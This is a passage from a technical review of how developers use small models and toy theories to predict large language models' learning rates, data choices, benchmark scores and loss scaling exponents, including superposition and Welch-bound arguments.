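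A developer can instead measure the best learning rate in several small runs and fit a formula to it. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their small models had between 550 million and 3 billion parameters and trained on about 120 billion tokens. For $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the fitted rule was

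$$\eta \propto N^{-0.22} D^{-0.35}$$

Doubling the model size lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%, but μP's original rules deal only with width.

Zhou and colleagues compared this formula with an extended version of μP that also adjusted for depth, weight decay and training length, and that was tuned on a model with 2 billion parameters. They used each method to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The fitted formula gave better results at both sizes. After another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the formula scored 43.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 42.2% for the one trained with μP. On a similar test in Chinese, the formula's model scored 42.8% and the μP model 40.6%.

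These are modest differences between a few expensive runs. They are evidence against using μP by default at this scale, but not against using small models to choose the learning rate, since both methods did so. But a fitted formula gives no indication of where it will stop working, and Zhou and colleagues did not look for that point.

Zhou and colleagues also searched for separate learning rates for the embeddings and three other groups of parameters, and found no significant improvement over a single rate. This seems to conflict with Kalra and Barkeshli's finding that a single rate trains the embeddings too slowly. Zhou and colleagues think that newer architectures have made training more robust, particularly by normalising the signals that attention compares. When they left out this normalisation, the attention signals began to grow with width, as the theory behind μP predicts. An architectural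 change may therefore have fixed part of the problem that μP was meant to solve. If so, results from older small models would be a poor guide to newer large ones.

### Choosing the training data

Developers also use small models to decide how to filter text, how strictly to remove duplicates and how to mix sources. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) describes several automated methods. DoReMi uses a small model to select a fixed mixture for a larger run, and RegMix selects one by fitting a regression to the results of many small runs.

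The simplest method is for a data team to train one small model on each candidate dataset, with identical settings to keep the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, show that this can give the wrong answer, because each dataset has its own best settings. They trained 125-million-parameter models on a web dataset called DCLM and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. At one common learning rate, the original gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both. A team's choice of dataset could therefore depend on a learning rate it had picked with little thought.

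The team that trains the large model will tune its settings for whichever dataset it receives. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that datasets should be compared by the loss each gives after tuning. Tuning every small model separately would allow that comparison at the small scale, but it takes many more runs. To avoid those runs, they propose training the small models with a learning rate far below normal, about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ instead of $3 \times 10^{-4}$.

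They explain the reversals by considering a single training step. The improvement in loss on test text is approximately

$$\text{improvement} \approx p\,\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}q\,\eta^2$$

Here $p$ is large when the training text moves the model in a direction that lowers the loss on the test text, and $q$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards along that direction. When the learning rate $\eta$ is tiny, the first term determines the ranking. Suppose dataset A has $p = 10$ and $q = 100$, while dataset B has $p = 9$ and $q = 60$. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.095 and B by 0.087. At 0.1, B lowers it more, by 0.60 compared with 0.50 for A.

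In the same example, if each dataset gets its own best learning rate, A improves the loss by 0.50 and B by 0.675, so the ranking at the tiny rate is wrong. The one-step argument therefore explains why rankings reverse, but it doesn't establish that a tiny rate shows which dataset is better after tuning. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for very wide networks in which only the output weights learn. For ordinary language models, the evidence is experimental.

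Wang and colleagues built 23 datasets by varying the mixture of sources, the quality filter, the removal of duplicates and the underlying web collection. They did more than 20,000 training runs with three families of models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and tuned the large models separately for each dataset. They compared the models' rankings of the datasets using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. At normal learning rates, the rankings from three small models of 70 to 125 million parameters had correlations below 0.75 with the ranking from a larger model. Learning rates below $10^{-4}$ raised all three correlations above 0.92. The correlation between the rankings from a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was above 0.95.

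The correlation can be high even when the top of the ranking is badly wrong, so they also measured how much loss a wrong choice would add. They imagined a team that keeps the few datasets its small model ranks highest, tries them all at full size and uses the best. With a normal learning rate and a short list, the team's loss could be more than 0.25 above the best available. With tiny learning rates, the gap was consistently much smaller.

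A small model trained at such a low learning rate learns very little, so its loss is a very poor predictor of the large model's loss. Lowering the rate also made the small model less like the large one, but Wang and colleagues made better decisions with it because the change removed an error that varied from one dataset to another.

Going from 125 million to 1 billion parameters, with data growing in proportion, takes only 64 times as much compute. The gap between data teams' small runs and frontier models is much larger. Each model in these experiments also saw its training text only once. A large model may have to repeat a small, high-quality collection many times, while a small model can finish training before it runs out of new text. The small run would then overstate the collection's value for the large model. Wang and colleagues leave open how to shrink a dataset so that the small run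 repeats text as much as the large one would.

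## Can small models predict what a large model will be able to do?

Developers care about loss mainly because they expect a model with lower loss to solve more mathematics problems or write better code. Formulas that forecast scores on such tasks are called downstream scaling laws.

The usual forecast has two steps. Developers first predict the large model's loss from its compute. They then convert the loss $L$ into a score, using a second curve fitted to models they have already trained. That curve is often S-shaped:

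$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss at which a model gets half the questions right, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3, using the loss on the correct answers to test questions instead of the loss on general text.

Suppose $k$ is 10, $L_0$ is 2.0, and the large model will reach a loss of 2.0 and score 50%. If the first step predicts a loss of 1.98, which is 0.02 (1%) too low, the predicted score is 55%. At a loss of 2.4, where the curve is nearly flat, the same 0.02 error would change the predicted score by only 0.4 points. Loss forecasts therefore have to be most accurate where an ability is improving fastest.

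The second step can fail even if the loss forecast is perfect. Suppose the developer has only two small models, with losses of 2.4 and 2.3 and true scores of 1.8% and 4.7%. On a test of 200 questions, they happen to get 5 and 8 right. An S-curve fitted to those two results predicts that the large model will score 15%, when its true score is 50%.

### Going straight from compute to score

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and fitted scores directly to compute $C$:

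$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is the score, adjusted on multiple-choice benchmarks so that random guessing counts as zero. The direct formula was fitted to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs and tested on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average relative error was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. Judging by the results for individual benchmarks, these averages appear to cover only five multiple-choice benchmarks. Across all twelve benchmarks in the study, the direct formula's average error was 4.7%. Its error was 9.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.4% on a programming benchmark.

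Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger errors to the second step amplifying mistakes from the first. That is plausible, but the two-step curves also fitted the training runs worse on average than the direct formula did, so part of the difference may come from an unsuitable choice of curves.

The direct formula also needs small models that can already do some of the task. When fitting it, Krajewski and colleagues excluded any run that scored less than 5 points above random guessing, because such scores were too noisy.

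### Why an ability can seem to appear suddenly

Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its chance of success is the same at every step. Its score is then the accuracy per step multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy per step | Score on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

If a model gets each step right half the time, it has a 91% chance of solving none of the tasks on a test of 100 tasks that each require ten correct steps. A developer who saw only the test scores might conclude that small models lack the ability, even though their accuracy per step was improving steadily.

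Grading each step would reveal this improvement, but forecasting the score would still be hard. If the developer expects a per-step accuracy of 0.95 but the large model reaches 0.94 or 0.96, its score will be 54% or 66% instead of 60%. Real steps also differ in difficulty, and a model can sometimes correct its own mistakes.

Taking logarithms helps, because the logarithm of the ten-step score is ten times the logarithm of the accuracy per step. If the logarithm of the accuracy per step follows a power law in compute, the logarithm of the ten-step score does too, which may be part of the reason Krajewski's formula fits. OpenAI used a similar measure to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a programming test, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. Krajewski and colleagues note that the overall trend was smooth, but results on individual problems could get worse with scale.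 Logarithms don't help when the score is zero, because zero has no logarithm.

Researchers disagree about how many sudden improvements result from the way models are scored. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many improvements no longer look sudden under a measure that gives partial credit. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that even under such measures, some abilities stay at chance until a model's loss falls below a threshold. If Du and colleagues are right, small models whose loss is still above that threshold may provide no usable evidence about when the ability will appear.

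### How often is the trend predictable?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, for example

$$\text{score} = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On each of the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy.

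Some of the remaining 61% may still be predictable by other methods. For example, a task whose scores follow a clean S-curve fails the criterion, but a forecaster with data from the steep part of the curve might predict it well. All 46 tasks come from one set of experiments, so the percentage could differ in others.

The meta-analysis also shows that a trend can easily change with the text used to measure the loss. Gadre's group had trained models on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, both sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, switching from C4 text to code reversed which training data looked better. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains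 much more code than C4, so training on it lowers the loss on code without improving answers to ordinary questions as much.

Changing the experimental set-up had similar effects. Two research groups tested models on CommonsenseQA, using different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. One found a clean trend, while the other found that scores rose and fell. On a test called BoolQ, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

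Changing the model family can cause larger prediction errors than changing the model's size. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula based on compute and prompt length to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the formula's predictions were at most 3.1 points too high on arithmetic, common sense and translation. For Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, which took less compute to train than either of the fitted models, its common-sense prediction was 26 points too low.

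No single formula suits every task, so *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to continue accuracy curves. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-curve. But it needs the earlier part of a model's accuracy curve, which a developer does not have before training begins.

### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

Prasanna Mayilvahanan and others found in 2025 that models pre-trained on the same data have about the same abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, architecture, hyperparameters or tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding in their later work on small-scale experiments, and they checked it with pre-norm and post-norm transformers of up to 134 million parameters. On several tasks easy enough for small models, both architectures followed the same curve relating loss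 to accuracy.

This correspondence lets a developer choose between architectures without predicting any ability. If one architecture needs less compute than another to reach any given loss, it also needs less compute to reach any ability that depends on loss. But the developer can't use the correspondence to predict which abilities a model will have at a loss that no model has yet reached. As Lourie and colleagues acknowledge, the developer also can't use it to choose training data, because changing the data breaks it.

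In 2023, however, Hong Liu and colleagues found that models with nearly the same loss could perform very differently on later tasks. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as an ability. A base model's answers to test questions could depend closely on its loss while its response to fine-tuning does not.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested how well loss predicts performance when models differ in both their training data and their later training. They ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the models' loss on web text and their scores on difficult reasoning tests averaged only 0.36. This is consistent with Mayilvahanan's finding, which requires the same training data, but companies that compare their own model with a competitor's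 face the same differences in training as Patel's study.

### Scoring a small model on someone else's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still find the next step of a correct solution plausible when it reads the earlier ones. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, which appeared in September 2025, uses this to get information from models too small to score well. Its method, rBridge, takes a solution written by a frontier model and measures how much probability the small model gives to each token. For each token, the small model's score is

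$$-\log p_{\text{small}} \times w$$

where $w$ is larger when the frontier model was more confident of the token. The weighting is meant to emphasise the reasoning over details such as line breaks.

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model tended to fall as training continued, while larger models improved, which showed the need for a different measure. The main experiment compared 1-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models after equal amounts of training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. The researchers fitted a curve from the small model's rBridge score to the large model's accuracy and tested it on checkpoints (saved versions of the models) left out of the fit. Across six reasoning tests, the average error was 1.5 points, compared with 19.8 points when they used the small model's own accuracy.

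Most of the improvement came from measuring probabilities instead of accuracy. Using the small model's loss on the benchmarks' own reference answers brought the error down to 3.3 points. Using the frontier model's solutions instead reduced it to 1.54, and adding the weights reduced it only slightly further, to 1.48. More importantly, fitting the curve requires checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model, so *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* does not show that the method can predict the performance of a larger model that nobody has trained.

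A second experiment comes closer to what a developer needs. The researchers fitted curves relating a 1-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one on one dataset, then used them to predict the larger model's scores after training on a second dataset. The predicted score was 8.22% on GSM8K, where the model scored 8.26%, and 54.3% on CommonsenseQA, where it scored 44.6%. The predictions correctly identified the better dataset on all five tests, but the experiment compared only two datasets.

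Patel and colleagues extended the idea in May 2026 with 80 measures of how closely a model follows an expert's text, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely. The experts in these experiments were AI models, but the method could also use solutions by human experts.

A combination of these measures ranked the 18 reasoning models with an average correlation of 0.81 on tests not used to choose the combination. rBridge's correlation was only 0.33, although it had done well on successive checkpoints of a single model. A measure can therefore track one model's progress closely and still be poor at comparing different model families. The experiment did not use small models to predict the performance of larger ones, because every model had to process the expert solutions itself.

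Patel and colleagues used small models with 4 to 90 million parameters to rank 25 training datasets for a 1-billion-parameter target model. Their best measure ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. They picked that measure after seeing the results, so a developer choosing one in advance might do worse. They also tested the target on fairly easy multiple-choice questions, not difficult reasoning.

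The third experiment predicted the final accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from its first 80,000 training steps, about an eighteenth of the run. The typical error over ten tests was 2.4 points, less than half that of simpler forecasts from loss or compute. But on five of the ten tests, one of them was more accurate.

Hinted scaling laws, which worked on GSM8K with small training runs as described earlier, are a better test of extrapolating to larger models. A hint can be the first part of a worked solution, the whole solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model's influence on each token the small model generates. More help raises scores in much the same way as more compute, so van Adrichem and colleagues fit one formula to both, then set the amount of help to zero to predict scores without hints.

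Hints also improved forecasts for families of released models that had gone through fine-tuning and other later training. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score near 100% on a mathematics competition. It scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across all the families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

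These forecasts still depend on careful small runs. In the GSM8K experiment, the average error over different choices of small models was 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several random seeds at each size, but 10.2 points with one seed. The tests of all these methods differ in how far they went beyond the data used for fitting:

| Forecast | Data used for the forecast | Test | Larger than the models in the fit? |
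|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski's direct formula | Runs up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs | Runs with up to 6.7 times as much | Yes |
| Montgomery's formula | Llama-2, 7 and 13 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion | Yes |
| Hints on GSM8K | Runs up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs | One run of $10^{23}$ FLOPs | Yes, with 1,000 times the compute |
| rBridge, reasoning scores | Checkpoints with 1 and 32 billion parameters | Other checkpoints of the same models | No |
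| Patel's dataset ranking | Models with 4 to 90 million parameters | Models with 1 billion | Yes, but only for ranking |
| Patel's accuracy forecast | Early checkpoints with 7 billion parameters | The same model after more training | No |

### Estimating a score from a few questions

Even when a large model exists, testing it fully can be expensive. Van Adrichem estimates that one attempt by a frontier model at a cyberattack exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000. Researchers therefore try to estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from a small subset of it.

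*Learning More from Less* (2026) describes one such method, which rates each question by the share of earlier models that answered it correctly. After the new model answers the subset, a regression relates its answers to those ratings and predicts its answers to the remaining questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) notes that such methods have needed earlier models' answers to a common set of questions.

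Scores estimated from a subset of benchmark questions, chosen using earlier models' results, are least trustworthy for a model stronger than all the earlier ones. Suppose every earlier model failed the same 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. Those questions don't distinguish the earlier models from one another, so a method that selects informative questions may leave them all out. Now suppose two new models each answer 95% of the other 800 correctly, but one solves 10% of the hard questions and the other 60%. Their full scores are 78% and 88%, but they get the same estimate if they give the same answers on the subset.

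The subset could pass every test on earlier models and still have this fault, because those models solved none of the omitted questions. Including some hard questions helps, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. With ten hard questions and a true success rate of 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. The size of the errors for real frontier models has to be measured, but the risk is greatest for the models whose new abilities matter most to a safety evaluator.

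Another way to save money is to run fewer benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected public scores of 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model accounted for most of the pattern in the scores. Five benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other public scores with a median error of 3.9 points. That is accurate enough for a rough profile, but competing models often differ by less than that. A model with an ability its predecessors lacked could also depart from the pattern.

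### After reinforcement learning and with tools

Reinforcement learning changes which answers a model gives, and tools let it do more with those answers, so its ability can improve without any fall in pretraining loss. Suppose a model gets each step of the ten-step task right 80% of the time. If it can run a program that detects every mistake, and can retry each failed step once, its accuracy per step rises to 96% and its score on the whole task rises from 11% to 66%, although its weights, and therefore its pretraining loss, are unchanged.

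Some predictability remains after later training. When the rBridge researchers briefly fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on example answers, the small model's scores still predicted the larger model's accuracy to within 1.3 points on average, again using a curve fitted to the large model's own checkpoints. Patel and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model through its later training and could extrapolate their measures to nearly twice the amount of training used in the fit. Van Adrichem's results for released model families also suggest that size can predict scores when a developer treats every model in a family similarly.

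All these results concern questions that a model answers in a single turn. They give no direct evidence about agents that search the web, run code and work on a task for hours, whose performance also depends on their tools and how long they may keep trying. Forecasters can extrapolate agents' performance directly, as they do with time horizons, but a change in tools or post-training can break the trend even if the loss forecast is right.

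Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest adapting hints to agents by replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish the task. Small models could then show some ability on tasks they would otherwise always fail. But if larger models succeed by a different route, perhaps one they discovered during reinforcement learning, the small models' ability to finish the replayed attempt may be a poor predictor of how the larger ones will do.

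## What have toy networks and solvable theories predicted about real language models?

A developer can extrapolate from a small language model to a large one without knowing why loss falls, because the two models are so similar. A toy network processes no text and has no transformer layers, so its behaviour is evidence about a language model only if the two share a mechanism. Of the mechanisms studied this way, researchers have given the most attention to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

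### How the toy network works

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. One possible reason was that the models had more features to store than they had neurons. To study this, they built a toy network whose features they chose themselves.

Each input $x$ consists of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ squeezes the input into a hidden layer $h$ with only $m$ numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

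$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighting each feature by an importance the experimenters choose. Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the hidden layer stores one feature.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the $m$ most important features and dropping the rest, however rarely the features occur. The ReLU lets a network with a single hidden number store two equally important features in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first feature is present, $h$ is positive, the first output is right, and the ReLU turns the second output from a negative number into a correct zero. Errors occur only when both features are present.

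If each feature is present with probability $p$, this arrangement has an average loss of $p^2/3$. Storing only the first feature and always guessing the average for the second has an average loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing therefore has the lower loss whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.1$, dropping a feature gives about nine times the loss of sharing. When both features are always present, sharing gives four times the loss of dropping one.

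As predicted, a trained network with 20 features and 5 dimensions kept the five most important features when its inputs were dense. As the inputs became sparser, it also stored less important features in opposite pairs, and later arranged more and more features in other shapes. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed much the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute the absolute values of features in superposition, which showed that these features could be used in computation as well as recovered.

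### Looking for the features of a language model

Elhage and colleagues suggested that a language model in effect noisily simulates a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. This would explain why some neurons respond to one thing and others to many. It also implies that researchers could recover the features as directions in the model's internal activity. They had preliminary evidence linking this to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer.

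Sparse dictionary methods are the main attempt to recover the features. Researchers record a language model's activity $h$ on a large amount of text, then train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite it as

$$h \approx \sum_k f_k d_k$$

where the $d_k$ are directions from a very long list and most of the $f_k$ are zero for any one piece of text. If the toy is a good guide, those directions should be the model's features. Dictionary methods have extracted millions of such directions from language models, as Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) note in *Emergent phases of superposition*. But a long list is weak confirmation, because a dictionary method returns one whatever activity it receives.

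Two results from 2025 were disappointing. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the random seed, and found that about 30% of the directions matched. The toy model has one correct list of directions, so a method that finds it should find it again with a different seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using sparse autoencoder features to detect harmful intent in kinds of prompt that were absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activity, did better, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

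These results don't refute superposition, since a linear probe finds a direction and its success fits the idea that models store features as directions. They fit less well with the assumption that a model has a single list of separate features, each switching on independently. The toy model has such a list only because its designers built it in. In a language model, features may come in related groups or blend into one another. Many different dictionaries could then describe the same activity about equally well, and the single correct list would be an artefact of how the toy was built.

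Because the toy network's features are known, it can be used to check whether a method for analyzing networks gives the right answer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The correct result is one matrix per feature, with zeros everywhere except in that feature's column. Failing such a simple test would count heavily against a method, but passing it would show little about networks whose features are less separate.

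*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions because measuring superposition exactly requires knowing the true features. It reports that changing the amount of superposition in the toy changes how vulnerable the network is to adversarial examples, and that changing the vulnerability changes the amount of superposition. This gives Elhage's suggestion causal support in the toy, but establishing the same for language models would require a way to measure their superposition.

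Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, use toy models to study another problem that crowding may cause. If features share dimensions, some of the apparent connections between them may be side effects of the sharing, with no useful function. They consider this a central issue for explaining how a model works in general and not just on one example.

### Why crowding costs about one over width

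A toy model can also make a numerical prediction that doesn't require anyone to identify the features. Suppose a hidden layer with $m$ dimensions stores feature $i$ along a direction $w_i$ of length 1. When feature $j$ is present, it adds $w_i \cdot w_j$, the overlap of the two directions, to the reading for feature $i$. The resulting squared error is proportional to the square of that overlap.

The squared overlap of two random directions $w_i$ and $w_j$ averages $1/m$, where $m$ is the width. If we rotate the axes so that $w_i$ lies along the first one, the overlap is the first coordinate of $w_j$. The squares of all $m$ coordinates of $w_j$ add up to 1, and they all have the same average because the direction is random. Doubling the width therefore halves the average error from interference.

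Training could do better than random directions, but not by much. For $\nu$ directions in $m$ dimensions, a result called the Welch bound implies that the average squared overlap is at least

$$\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}$$

With 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap between feature directions is at least 0.00098, compared with 0.00100 for random directions. Training can therefore reduce the average by only 2%, though it can give common features smaller overlaps by giving rare ones larger overlaps.

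Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested the argument on a version of Elhage's toy model with 10,240 features. They controlled superposition through weight decay. Ordinary decay left most features with vectors near zero, so the network did not represent them. Reversing the decay for short vectors pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, which put all the features in superposition.

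When superposition was weak, the loss came almost entirely from features the network did not represent, so how fast it fell with width depended on how common those features were. If the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the loss falls roughly as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$, where $m$ is the width. At $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. When superposition was strong, doubling the width roughly halved the loss for a wide range of frequency patterns. The loss fell even faster only when a few features were far more common than the rest, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5.

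### What the width law gets right in language models

To compare the toy model with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. A vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens has to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. In the matrix that converts a model's final activations into token scores, the average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to one over the model's width. Overlaps between random directions would shrink at the same rate, so this isn't evidence that training arranged the tokens well. But the prediction about loss requires only that the overlaps shrink at this rate.

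They then fitted the losses of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models, which ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, as the sum of a term that falls as a power of width and a remainder that depends on the model family and the test text. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 by multiplying the known exponent for loss against model size, 0.35, by the exponent for model size against width, 2.52. Both results are close to the predicted value of 1, but each falls below it by about twice its stated uncertainty.

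This is a good result for a network with no transformer layers and a different loss function. But wider language models are usually deeper too, so a fit to width alone also includes the benefit of depth. Liu and colleagues suppose that the two benefits grow at about the same rate. They also point out that developers going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters have mostly added depth, so the width law is best supported at sizes smaller than those where developers would most like to use it. An exponent near 1 also doesn't prove that superposition is the cause, because another toy theory predicts an exponent of 1 from many noisy copies of the same computation averaging out their errors.

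The reversed weight decay could be a construction artefact as well. Language models show strong superposition without it, and Liu and colleagues leave the reason open. In their later study of the same toy, Guo and colleagues asked when a network will store every feature. They made all features equally common and found a critical width of roughly

$$m^* \sim \bar{E}\,\ln\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

for $n$ features of which $\bar{E}$ are present at a time on average. Below this width, the network ignores some features entirely and widening it barely reduces the loss. Above it, the network stores them all and the loss falls as one over width. With 10,000 features and 50 present at a time, the formula gives 265, to be multiplied by a constant that is not far from 1.

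Whether a language model is above its critical width depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are tokens and one is present at a time, the critical width is tiny. If a model has a million abstract features with a thousand present at a time, the formula gives a critical width of about 6,900, which is more than the width of many language models. Nobody knows how many features real models have or how many are present at a time. If the toy model applies to language models, their measured exponents suggest that they are above the critical width.

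### Exponents that the data cannot change

The width law is one part of a broader theory that Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore set out in *Neural Scaling Universality*. Their formula for the loss is

$$L = L_0 + a\,\tau^{-1/3} + b\,m^{-1} + c\,\ell^{-1}$$

where $\tau$ is training time (the sum of the learning rates over all steps), $m$ is width, $\ell$ is the number of layers and $L_0$ is the floor. Each exponent comes from a general mechanism. Language models use a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities, and as those probabilities concentrate on a few tokens, the gradients fade and progress slows to the one-third power of time. The one over width comes from superposition. The one over depth comes from layers that make similar corrections, whose errors average out like those of repeated measurements.

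Liu and Gore borrow the idea of a universality class from physics, arguing that changing the text or the details of the architecture changes the coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$ but not the exponents. A transformer has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as the cube root of the parameter count. The formula then implies that the part of the loss due to limited size should fall with an exponent of one-third. If learning rate and batch size stay the same, training time is proportional to the amount of text, so data should also have an exponent of one-third. Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla runs gave exponents of 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data.

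### Exponents computed from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, reach a different conclusion about data. They start from the fact that words far apart in a text are less strongly related than words close together. Suppose the strength of the relation between tokens $n$ places apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$. A model can learn to use a relation only if it stands out from chance, and in a text of $P$ tokens chance relations have a strength of about $P^{-1/2}$. Setting the two equal gives the furthest distance at which earlier tokens help:

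$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The second ingredient is how much a longer context helps. If the best achievable loss with $n$ earlier tokens approaches its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$, then a model that can use $n^*$ of them has a loss above the floor proportional to

$$(n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$ give an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. With these values, ten times as much text should extend the useful context 3.7-fold and cut the loss above the floor by 35%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141 ± 0.025.

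Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on both collections, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates. In a stricter test, they compared the loss curves for predictions from different numbers of earlier tokens. Rescaling with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ made these curves nearly coincide, which would be surprising if the theory were wrong.

The researchers describe the theory as having no free parameters because they didn't adjust anything to match the overall loss curve, but it still involves some judgement. They estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained language models, since nobody can count all long contexts directly, although different architectures gave consistent values. On WikiText, the relation between tokens weakens at one rate up to a distance of about 32 and at another beyond it, and they used only the first rate. Their models learned to use at most a few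 tens of earlier tokens. Frontier models read more than 100,000 tokens at a time and train on trillions, so the theory's main assumption, that distance is what limits learning, may not hold for them.

### Scaling without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues found that a transformer's loss can fall as a power law in both model size and data even when the data contains no power laws. They were testing an explanation many theorists have supposed, that loss follows a power law because text does. Word frequencies, for example, fall roughly as one over rank. They generated a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 connections, then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next step of a walker who moves to a random neighbour each time. Neither the frequencies of the nodes nor the probabilities of the steps follow a power law, and the influence of the walker's starting node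 decays exponentially.

They then made the data gradually more like language. One dataset came from a model that chooses each token by looking only at the one before, and others came from small transformers trained on web text. Two-layer transformers gave these average exponents:

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
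| Text from a model that sees one earlier token | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data doesn't, but the experiments don't explain where the exponents come from. A program that counted the walker's steps would improve with an exponent of 1, faster than the transformers' 0.75, so learning the table of probabilities can't fully explain the transformers' scaling. Experiments on random graphs can also show that another cause of scaling exists without showing that it is the cause in language.

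### Where the theories conflict

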